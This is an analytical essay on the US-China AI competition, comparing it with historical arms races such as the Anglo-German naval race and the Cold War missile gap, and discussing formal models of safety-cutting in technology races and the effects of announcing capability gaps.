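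Those who say China is racing toward AGI can point to statements by its government and companies. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence," and the next month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. Chinese company leaders have been more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, as Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. By September he was describing AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI first,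 and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI.

The case that China is prioritizing adoption rests on what the central government has since asked for. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and software and for a strong focus on applications. A few months later he asked whether every province really needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. He was complaining about duplication, so the remark doesn't show indifference to AGI. But a leader who thought the next few data centers would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to make that complaint. Chinese companies have also kept giving away many of their best models, which helps both adoption and rivals.

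Spending can't settle whether China is racing. China's disclosed private investment in AI is a small fraction of America's, and if the Chinese government thought AGI was near and decisive, one would expect it to spend far more. But it can't freely buy the chips it would spend the money on. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Low spending could therefore mean that China wants to race but can't get the hardware, or that it prefers adoption.

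Adopting AI across the economy may also be a way to pursue AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University describe an effort to embed AI across a large Chinese city's factories, commerce and public administration. They argue that systems which learn from this real-world data could give China another path to AGI that relies less on ever larger language models. If they are right, the factory robots are evidence that China is pursuing AGI as well as adoption.

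On balance, the Chinese government is competing hard for industrial leadership, and some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. But there is little public evidence that Beijing is staking everything on a state-run sprint to build it first. Such a sprint might leave visible signs. For example, the government could pool scarce chips in one national project, divert them from ordinary commercial uses, or stop companies from publishing their best models. Secrecy could hide some of this, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

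### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the danger of talking about a race, even if nobody is racing, from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can do harm by encouraging governments to treat safety rules as a handicap and making it harder to discuss shared problems with the supposed opponent. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a common project whose benefits countries could share.

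In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was limited evidence of China pursuing the kind of race that Americans described, in which the first country to reach AGI gains decisive power over the rest. He feared that people would make the description true by acting on it.

A mistaken belief that China is racing could lead it to race, without anyone lying. Suppose American officials come to believe that China is racing to build AGI when it mainly wants to use AI to improve its factories. They loosen safety rules at home and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials doubt that Washington would go this far just to hold back factory software, and conclude that it expects something much bigger from AI. They put more money into frontier models. American intelligence agencies notice the spending and report that the original belief was correct.

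Parts of this story have already happened. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. China's State Council published its AI plan in 2017. Americans who wanted a bigger US effort then cited the Chinese plan in support, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress in 2021. American chip controls from 2022 onward gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. But none of this shows that talk of a race was the only cause. AlphaGo's victories demonstrated what the technology could do, and China would probably have noticed them even if no American had mentioned a race.

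The usual reply is that the competition is real whatever people call it. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One of the firms it quoted, Wedbush Securities, called it an arms race, but Wedbush advises investors on technology stocks and is not a neutral judge. China's own 2017 plan is better evidence, because it refers to first-mover advantage and the State Council wrote it years before the American chip controls. And a Chinese model that can break into a bank's network is dangerous to the bank even if its developer only wanted to sell cheap software.

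The reply rebuts the claim that there is no competition, but it doesn't answer Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower point. Two countries can compete fiercely in AI without believing that the first to reach AGI will dominate the other. That belief could make second place seem intolerable, and it is much more prominent in American statements than in Chinese ones. If Chinese leaders come to share it, American officials will have helped persuade them.

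### Why a declaration is hard to take back

The standard explanation, which James Fearon gave in 1994, is that leaders who take a public stand and then back down suffer politically at home. He called this an audience cost. He was writing about threats during crises, but a promise to win a race works in a similar way, because any later restraint can look like a decision to lose.

Trump could probably slow down in the AI race without offending most voters. About eight in ten Americans are concerned about AI's security threats, and large majorities in both parties favor more regulation, according to Homeland Security News Wire. But Trump has tied the race to his own standing and accused critics of AI of playing into the hands of people who want it stopped, possibly including China, which makes it awkward for him to agree with those critics later.

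The declaration has already limited what Trump's government does. In May 2026 he postponed an executive order that would reportedly have required AI developers to submit their models to federal agencies. He told reporters that he did not want to risk the American lead over China, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). In June he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls largely toothless.

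Financial interests also help keep the policy in place. The Straits Times describes Trump as reluctant to interfere with hundreds of billions of dollars in technology investment, some of which supports the wider stock market. Government offices have adopted the slogan too. The Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page opens with the race for global dominance. Agencies that receive tasks and staff to win a race have little reason to deny that it exists.

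Many companies welcomed the declaration because of the policies that came with it. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, reproduces business endorsements of the Action Plan. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praised the plan's mission to win the race and its removal of "roadblocks." The Business Roundtable, a lobby for large companies, liked the faster permits. Such supporters might lose these benefits if the race ended.

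A company that helped spread the idea of a race can't withdraw it alone. Amodei spent years arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and in September 2026 he asked for regulation that would slow every leading American developer, including his own company. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump replied within a day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

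## When have earlier arms races ended in war?

Most of the well-known arms races since 1840 did not end in war between the racing countries. But disputes between major powers have become wars about three times as often when an arms race came first.

### The statistical record

The statistical debate over whether arms races lead to war began with *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, smoothed out the yearly jumps and multiplied the two growth rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Nearly all the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, while very few of the others did.

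Other scholars soon found problems with Wallace's results. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates in military spending, so a build-up by one side could count as an arms race. Two countries that each increase spending by 10 percent a year score 100, but so do a country that increases it by 50 percent and a rival that increases it by 2 percent. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies separately, so the two world wars supplied a large share of his cases.

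Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the finding with disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years, and he stopped a single large war from counting many times. The link between arms races and war nearly vanished. If arms races made no difference, a link at least as strong as the one he found would still appear by chance about three times in ten.

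Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then applied Diehl's measure and a rival one to several sets of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and significant every time, even after she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. The table shows one of her tests that used Diehl's measure.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
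|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample both found that about a quarter of disputes during an arms race became wars, so they disagree less than it seems. The main difference is that Sample studied three times as many disputes. By her count, more than half of the wars began when there was no arms race.

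All three studies start from disputes, which could make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because the studies miss cases where a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this by studying pairs of rival states, whether or not they were in a dispute. They still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely.

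### Why the link does not prove that arming causes war

Governments that expect a war buy weapons, so arms races would tend to come before wars even if they did nothing to cause them. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wanted researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the new weapons themselves tempted someone to strike, indirect if arming strengthened the hardliners in each capital, who then chose war, and spurious if a quarrel over territory had produced both the arms race and the war. Tables like the one above can't distinguish these explanations, because all three would produce the same numbers.

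The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* that a state in a threatening enough position should arm even if doing so raises the risk of war. He considers a race dangerous when a state arms although its position doesn't require it, because this makes the state less secure and war needlessly likely. Britain's slow response to German rearmament in the 1930s is a familiar example of arming too little. For AI, Glaser's test would be whether "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance adds more to American security than China's response takes away, and nobody has measured either effect.

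### Huntington on long races and better weapons

Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, examined when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. He concluded that long races end in war less often than short ones, and that races to build better weapons end in war less often than races to build more of them.

He thought the danger was greatest at the start. A state that sees its superiority slipping away may attack while it still can. Or it may ignore the challenge at first, then rearm in a panic, which looks to the challenger like preparation for war. If the two countries get through this early period, each comes to expect the other's yearly arms increases, and eventually one may give up the race.

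Huntington listed 13 races, the last of them the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Of the other 12, five led directly into one of the world wars, after an average of about five years by his dates. The other seven lasted an average of 16 years and faded or ended in an agreement. These averages prove little by themselves, since a war cuts a race short, and counting the years of racing is a fairer test. All five races that led to war did so within their first seven years. The six races that lasted longer continued for another 64 years in total without leading to war, and the Cold War continued for more than three decades after he wrote.

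That is decent support for Huntington's claim about length, but four of the five wars were part of the Second World War, so the evidence comes from only a couple of great conflicts. The result also depends on when he counts a race as over. He dates the end of the naval race between Britain and Germany to 1912, when it slackened. If he had extended it to 1914, one of his long races would have ended in war.

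Huntington bases his claim about quality on cost and equality. A race in numbers takes more and more men and money, and governments stir up hatred of the enemy to justify the sacrifice, until war can seem better than further preparation. A race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while the navy was adopting a revolutionary battleship. Each invention also makes the leader's existing weapons less useful and lets rivals start again nearly level. By Huntington's reckoning, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

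The AI race fits the claim about length fairly well if it began with China's 2017 plan, because it has already lasted longer than the period in which Huntington's five wars began. But if it began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it is in its fourth year and still within that period.

The claim about quality fits less well. Developers do compete to build better models, and a Chinese lag that has stayed within several months looks like the rough equality Huntington expected. But they also compete to own more chips, which is a very expensive race in numbers. Huntington thought rivals could keep up because a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity, and news of it leaks out meanwhile. A company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines in far less time, so it might use a breakthrough widely before its rival could respond. And if AI speeds up AI research, the leader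 would start each new round ahead instead of level with its rival.

He also wrote that with rapid innovation, arms races are "always beginning, never ending." He meant this to be reassuring, but that is in tension with his view that arms races are most dangerous at the beginning.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Among earlier arms races, the British-German naval race looks most like the AI race. It was public, it lasted more than a decade, and one side was always ahead. In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet, aiming for two capital ships (the biggest warships) for every three of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the program's architect, meant the fleet to deter Britain and pressure it into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

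Tirpitz at first thought a fleet smaller than Britain's would be enough. His "risk theory" called for a navy strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to defend itself against France or Russia afterwards. Huntington considers this a mistake, since a weaker fleet was unlikely to do that much damage. The theory also depended on France and Russia being hostile to Britain, but Britain settled its differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Huntington thinks the German fleet helped drive the three countries together.

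Tirpitz also foresaw a "danger zone," the years when his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a British attack. He hoped that friendly diplomacy would get Germany through it. The British government never seriously considered attacking, but some senior figures talked of "Copenhagening" the German fleet, a reference to Britain's seizure of the Danish navy in 1807. German leaders repeatedly feared an attack. Any country that announces it will catch up with a rival runs a similar risk until it does.

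In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with only heavy guns in its main armament. It made every older battleship nearly obsolete. Two years later Britain led Germany 63 to 26 in older battleships, but only 12 to nine in authorized ships of the new type. Many British critics thought the navy had given up its lead, but Germany's strength in the new ships peaked at 64 percent of Britain's, in 1911. Huntington defends Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the design through, on the grounds that other navies were about to build such ships anyway and it was better for the leader to go first. People who want the United States to build more powerful AI before China does are making the same argument.

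Germany responded with laws in 1906 and 1908 that raised its building rate to three large ships a year and then to four. In 1909 many people in Britain became convinced that Germany was secretly building even faster. The British government ordered four extra Dreadnoughts as a precaution, but the fear proved groundless. Huntington uses the episode to show how suspicion can substitute for information in an arms race, even though battleships are among the easiest weapons to count. Americans made a similar mistake half a century later about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

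The competition was also a public spectacle, with both navies putting on fleet reviews and ship launches for the public and the press. According to 1914-1918-online, these displays kept the hostility alive even after the outcome was clear. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) quotes the courtier Lord Esher, who wrote in 1908: "Let Germany force the pace, but let England win the race." A year earlier, one of Tirpitz's advisers had warned that if Germany built faster, the world would blame it for starting an arms race.

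Money largely decided that outcome. Britain raised taxes in 1909 and could afford to stay ahead, while Germany struggled to pay for its ships and grew more worried about the French and Russian armies. Talks in Berlin in February 1912 failed because neither government would accept terms that hurt its position. Germany then shifted its effort back to the army, and even Tirpitz came to accept ten German capital ships for every 16 British ones. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 of the new battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

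### Did the naval race help cause the First World War?

The main argument against blaming the naval race for the First World War is that Britain had effectively won the race years earlier, and diplomats had learned to set the issue aside. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. Many historians of the Royal Navy also think it mattered less to British policy than people used to believe, because Britain was planning to defend a worldwide empire against several possible enemies.

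Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view when he later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war. That is too strong, since many arms races ended without war. A more modest claim is that losing the race added to German elites' panic that their country was losing its place among the leading powers, which made them willing to risk war in July 1914. The long antagonism also affected Britain's decision to fight once Germany had invaded Belgium and France.

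The modest version is more convincing because Germany's retreat from the naval race left more money for its army, and the land race of 1911 to 1914 did end in war. A British observer in 1912 could have concluded that the rivalry was cooling, but would have been right only about ships. A country that gives up on one race may move to another where its prospects are better, so a Chinese retreat from frontier models would not necessarily make relations safer.

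### Rising powers and the "Thucydides trap"

Some theorists think the overall balance of power matters more than any particular weapon. In *World Politics* (1958), A.F.K. Organski set out what is now called power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power draws level with the dominant one. He reasoned that a country far behind can't expect to win, and a country content with the existing order has little reason to fight. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found that major wars between the leading contenders came only when one was overtaking another, but that about half of these overtakings did not lead to war.

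Huntington believed that rough equality made war less likely, which is nearly the opposite. But in both theories, the period just before one side overtakes the other is dangerous.

In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison of Harvard popularized the idea of the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. It is named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison counted 16 such cases in 500 years, of which 12 ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late 15th century, Britain and the United States in the early 20th, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. He does not claim that war between the United States and China is inevitable.

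Critics object to how Allison chose his cases. No agreed rule defines a rising or a ruling power, and adding a few overlooked peaceful rises would change the share that ended in war. Most of the cases are also European. David Kang and Xinru Ma have argued that power transitions explain little about the history of East Asia, the region to which Allison applies the theory.

The coding is debatable too. Allison treats Japan in 1941 as a rising power challenging the United States, but Japan's economy was far smaller, and Huntington describes its attack as partly an attempt to act before a huge American naval program ended its advantage in the western Pacific. For 1914 Allison sets a rising Germany against Britain, although many German leaders were more afraid of Russia's growth. And 16 cases are very few. Even if the list were perfect and the cases were independent, 12 wars in 16 would be consistent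 with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent.

Power transition theory implies that a narrowing AI gap is more dangerous than a wide one, if AI largely determines national power and China is dissatisfied with its place. The Japanese case suggests that a widening gap can also be dangerous, if the country behind thinks this is its last good chance to fight.

### What carries over to AI

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI competition is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for unusually fast military build-ups by rivals, and military AI accounted for a very small part of defense spending. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. Scharre still feared that armed forces would rush AI into service without testing it properly, and that machines reacting to one another could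 escalate a fight faster than people could control it.

His point about spending also limits the use of the statistical record. Diehl's measure is based on military budgets, which don't include a private company's data centers. So it would be a mistake to take Sample's 26 percent as the chance that a dispute between Washington and Beijing becomes a war.

Miscounting is one problem from earlier arms races that also applies to AI, and it is probably worse there. In 1914 the German army thought the French army had 121,000 more men than its own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. A model's abilities are much harder to measure than the size of an army, as the conflicting estimates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed.

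Private developers make the AI race harder to stop. Mahnken and colleagues describe three possible drivers of arms races: new technology that governments feel unable to ignore, pressure from domestic industry and politicians, and reaction to a rival. All three applied to battleships, but governments placed the orders and could cancel them. AI companies have their own customers and investors, and the American ones compete with each other as well as with China. They would probably keep building even if the rivalry between the two governments ended.

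AI's civilian uses remove some of the financial pressure that ended earlier arms races. Argentina and Chile competed in warships from 1890 until the cost overwhelmed both. In 1901 Chile's president told an American diplomat that his country had to either use its weapons or reduce them, and the next year the two countries agreed to limit their navies. Cost also helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Because AI brings in revenue, unlike a battleship in peacetime, financial strain is less likely to push the United States or China into either war or an agreement.

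The speed of AI development makes the comparison with earlier arms races less reassuring. A battleship took years to build, which gave a rival time to notice and respond, while AI companies release new models every few months. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists when it reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, thought the real danger by then was a war that nobody wanted, and that being ahead in weapons would not help prevent it.

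The biggest difference is nuclear weapons. Huntington's first 12 races all ended before the atomic bomb existed, and the next, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them. In later work from 2002, Sample described the link between arms races and war among major powers as well established only for the period before the Second World War. Nuclear weapons don't rule out all fighting. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested them. But nuclear weapons give American and Chinese leaders a reason for caution that no one had in 1914, as long as neither side comes to believe that AI could disable the other's nuclear forces.

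## Does announcing a capability gap calm a rival or alarm it?

Announcing a capability gap is most likely to calm a rival when the gap is real, the rival can check it, and the leader accepts some limit on how it will use its advantage. Otherwise, the announcement is more likely to alarm it. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence because it is based mainly on two simple mathematical models and one Cold War episode.

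### The case for openness

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for fast and visible progress in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous part of the race is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals can do, what they want or what they will tolerate. Governments in that position assume the worst and arm, and they may think striking early is safer than falling behind. AI makes the problem worse because progress is hidden in private code and data centers, while satellites can count missiles. Her argument fits the bargaining model of war, in which secrecy about strength is one reason states fail to settle disputes peacefully.

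If uncertainty causes the danger, getting through the uncertain period quickly should reduce it. But Kreps assumes "a moderate level of transparency" during that period. Governments and competing companies would be able to see test results, the size of training runs and similar signs of progress, while designs and data stayed secret. Hardware audits and energy-use records could help confirm each side's claims. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival might react to a blockade or a sanction. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she isn't recommending a rush to build it in two years.

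Much of this depends on the transparency that Kreps assumes. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides could end up worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that fierce competition makes companies less careful. He notes that companies once held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks.

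A declared gap also falls short of what Kreps has in mind, because the leader chooses what to announce and its rival hears a conclusion but may not see the evidence.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about openness. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner may cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

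1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between zero and one. Safety costs time, so a team's score is its capability minus s. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

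Suppose two teams both know that one leads by Δ in capability. If the leader sets its safety at s, the trailing team can overtake only by setting its own safety slightly more than Δ lower, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the share of a safe win's value that a team loses when its rival wins instead. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses the s at which those two amounts are equal, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

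With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. In this model, then, widening a gap that everyone can see makes disaster less likely.

The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each percentage is an average over how capable the teams might turn out to be.

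| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks. Real governments know something about their own programs, so the last two columns matter more. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability. Making capabilities public reduces the danger in the third row, where enmity is modest and risk-taking strongly affects who wins.

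The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They give a team with performance k₁ a probability of e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)) of beating a team with performance k₂, where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, but 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

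Public information about capabilities can have two opposite effects, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. But when luck matters a great deal, cutting corners does little to improve the chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, is high. In their main illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches about 6.

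How decisive the AI race is remains hard to say. Decisiveness is probably high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. Companies build most frontier models by enlarging and improving earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness. But a breakthrough to AGI might depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, in which case decisiveness would be low.

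In both models the disaster is an accident, not a war. The players also learn one another's true capabilities, so nobody bluffs.

### The missile gap

The United States worried for about four years about a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. In August 1957, the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages."

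In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, but said he did not mean this as a threat. At the time he had given the Western powers six months to accept his terms over Berlin. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that two of the agency's 1959 papers accepted the claim about mass production as fact. The US defense secretary testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

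The next table compares the official American forecast of February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that analysts later established.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The analysts had reasons for their mistake besides Khrushchev's boasts. They could see the Soviets testing a missile, and they assumed that continued testing meant Moscow planned to deploy it widely. In fact Moscow had decided to build only a few of that cumbersome model and wait for a better one. By early 1960 the CIA still had not identified a single launch site outside the test range. One of its analysts estimated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been noticed. The Air Force, however,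 concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

Satellite photographs settled the question. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and they had improved greatly by the following summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also described the missile gap as a hoax. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate of September 21, which cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and said about 50, but even the lower estimate was at least two and a half times the actual number.

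Khrushchev apparently hoped that the Americans would believe they were hopelessly behind and give way. Instead, the Americans built more missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American force at 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, and explain the buildup with their model, in which a state that privately believes it is weak takes more risks.

That explanation fits only loosely, because the Americans were mostly adding missiles rather than skipping safety checks on a new invention. Fear of the Soviets was also not their only motive. Roswell Gilpatric, who had been deputy secretary of defense at the time, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the Air Force at first wanted several thousand new Minuteman missiles, partly because it saw the Navy getting ahead. He and the defense secretary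 recommended 1,000.

Sputnik demonstrated a real capability, and it also set off a race. President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry to launch a satellite, but he made the American program a priority after the Soviets launched theirs, and the United States followed four months later. The model fits this case better because the two countries turned out to be close in capability.

### Gilpatric's speech

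On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had nuclear superiority. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. Gilpatric counted 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, American forces could retaliate with a blow "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first."

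Gilpatric meant this to deter, but it could also alarm the Soviets, because an American force that much stronger after being hit might be able to destroy most of their force by striking first. Four ICBM launchers on open pads would have been easy targets. Gilpatric said that the United States did not seek to settle disputes by violence, but he also announced faster deliveries of missile submarines and greater capacity to build Minutemen. He added that if interference with Western rights led to fighting, the United States "does not intend to be defeated."

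The speech was official policy. President Kennedy read it in advance, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric said in 1986 that it was meant to convince Moscow that Washington would stand firm over Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. He could vouch only for its effect on the allies, whose defense ministers became easier to deal with.

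The effect of Gilpatric's speech on Berlin is doubtful. Khrushchev had dropped his latest deadline on October 17, four days before the speech, so the speech can't have caused that decision. The week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the divided city.

### Did it help put missiles in Cuba?

In the spring of 1962, about seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. The best argument for linking this decision to the speech is that the missiles addressed the weakness Gilpatric had made public. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had very few launchers that could reach the United States, but 250 to 300 for medium-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. Medium-range missiles could hit American cities from Cuba, and the Soviets planned to put 40 launchers there. Since they had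 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, the plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers within range of the United States.

Khrushchev gave this explanation some support in his memoirs, writing that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. But he said his main purpose was to protect Cuba, a concern that predated the speech. In July 1960 he had publicly suggested that Soviet rockets could support the Cubans. After the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, he promised Cuba "all necessary assistance." He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and may have wanted something to bargain with over Berlin.

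Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the myth of the missile gap contributed to the American deployment of missiles in Europe, which included those in Turkey. If so, Khrushchev's false boast about Soviet missiles may have done as much to bring about the Cuban crisis as Gilpatric's accurate claim of American superiority.

The effect of the announcement is also hard to separate from the effect of the imbalance it described. Long before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so in public, which ruined a bluff he had relied on for years. Evidence of how he interpreted this came late and partly from recollection. The Soviet press had barely begun to discuss Moscow's decisions when Garthoff published new details about them in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a quarter of a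 century later. The speech probably made the gamble of putting missiles in Cuba more attractive, but the imbalance and the threat to Cuba might well have led him to take it anyway.

Announcing superiority did not calm Washington either. A year after Gilpatric's speech, Kennedy and other officials implied that the missiles in Cuba were overturning the nuclear balance, as the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recounts.

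Kreps argues that the period from 1945 to 1962 shows how uncertainty produces crises, and the missile gap is a good example. But the worst crisis of the period, the Cuban missile crisis, came after satellites had cleared up most of the uncertainty about Soviet missiles. The Americans largely knew what missiles the Soviets had, but not what the Soviets would do next. The evidence from a longer period supports her argument better, because satellites later let both governments check compliance with the arms control agreements of the 1970s.

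The episode also fits poorly with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a rival that knows it is far behind has no reason to gamble. Khrushchev knew the Soviet Union was far behind and still took an enormous risk. In the model, a trailing team can compete only by being less safe, but a government can also look for a shortcut elsewhere.

In a related model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rival that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, as long as the two sides are only moderately hostile. But if they are bitter enemies, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. For a country that announces its lead, the degree of hostility may therefore matter more than the size of the lead.

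### Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cyber, the highest level on its own risk scale. Both companies were warning of a danger, but a rival government also learns from such a warning that an American company has a model that is unusually good at hacking. If the release is restricted, the government also learns that others can't freely use the model.

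China's documented conduct in the following months was mixed. Z.ai and Moonshot kept releasing strong open models. The Chinese government agreed to talks with Washington in September, and in November Xi called for coordination on safety while his ministries objected to the new American chip rule. None of this establishes that China was reacting to Mythos or Astra. The ministries were responding to the chip rule, and Xi was speaking about AI in general.

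Anything further is inference. The September talks came within weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, but the timing is weak evidence of alarm because governments usually prepare summits for months. The open releases are also weak evidence of calm. A country that felt it was in a desperate race might keep its best models to itself, but Z.ai and Moonshot are companies with customers to win, and they had probably begun work on those models before April. A Chinese budget or order that cited the American models, as American officials cited Khrushchev's boasts, would be better evidence.

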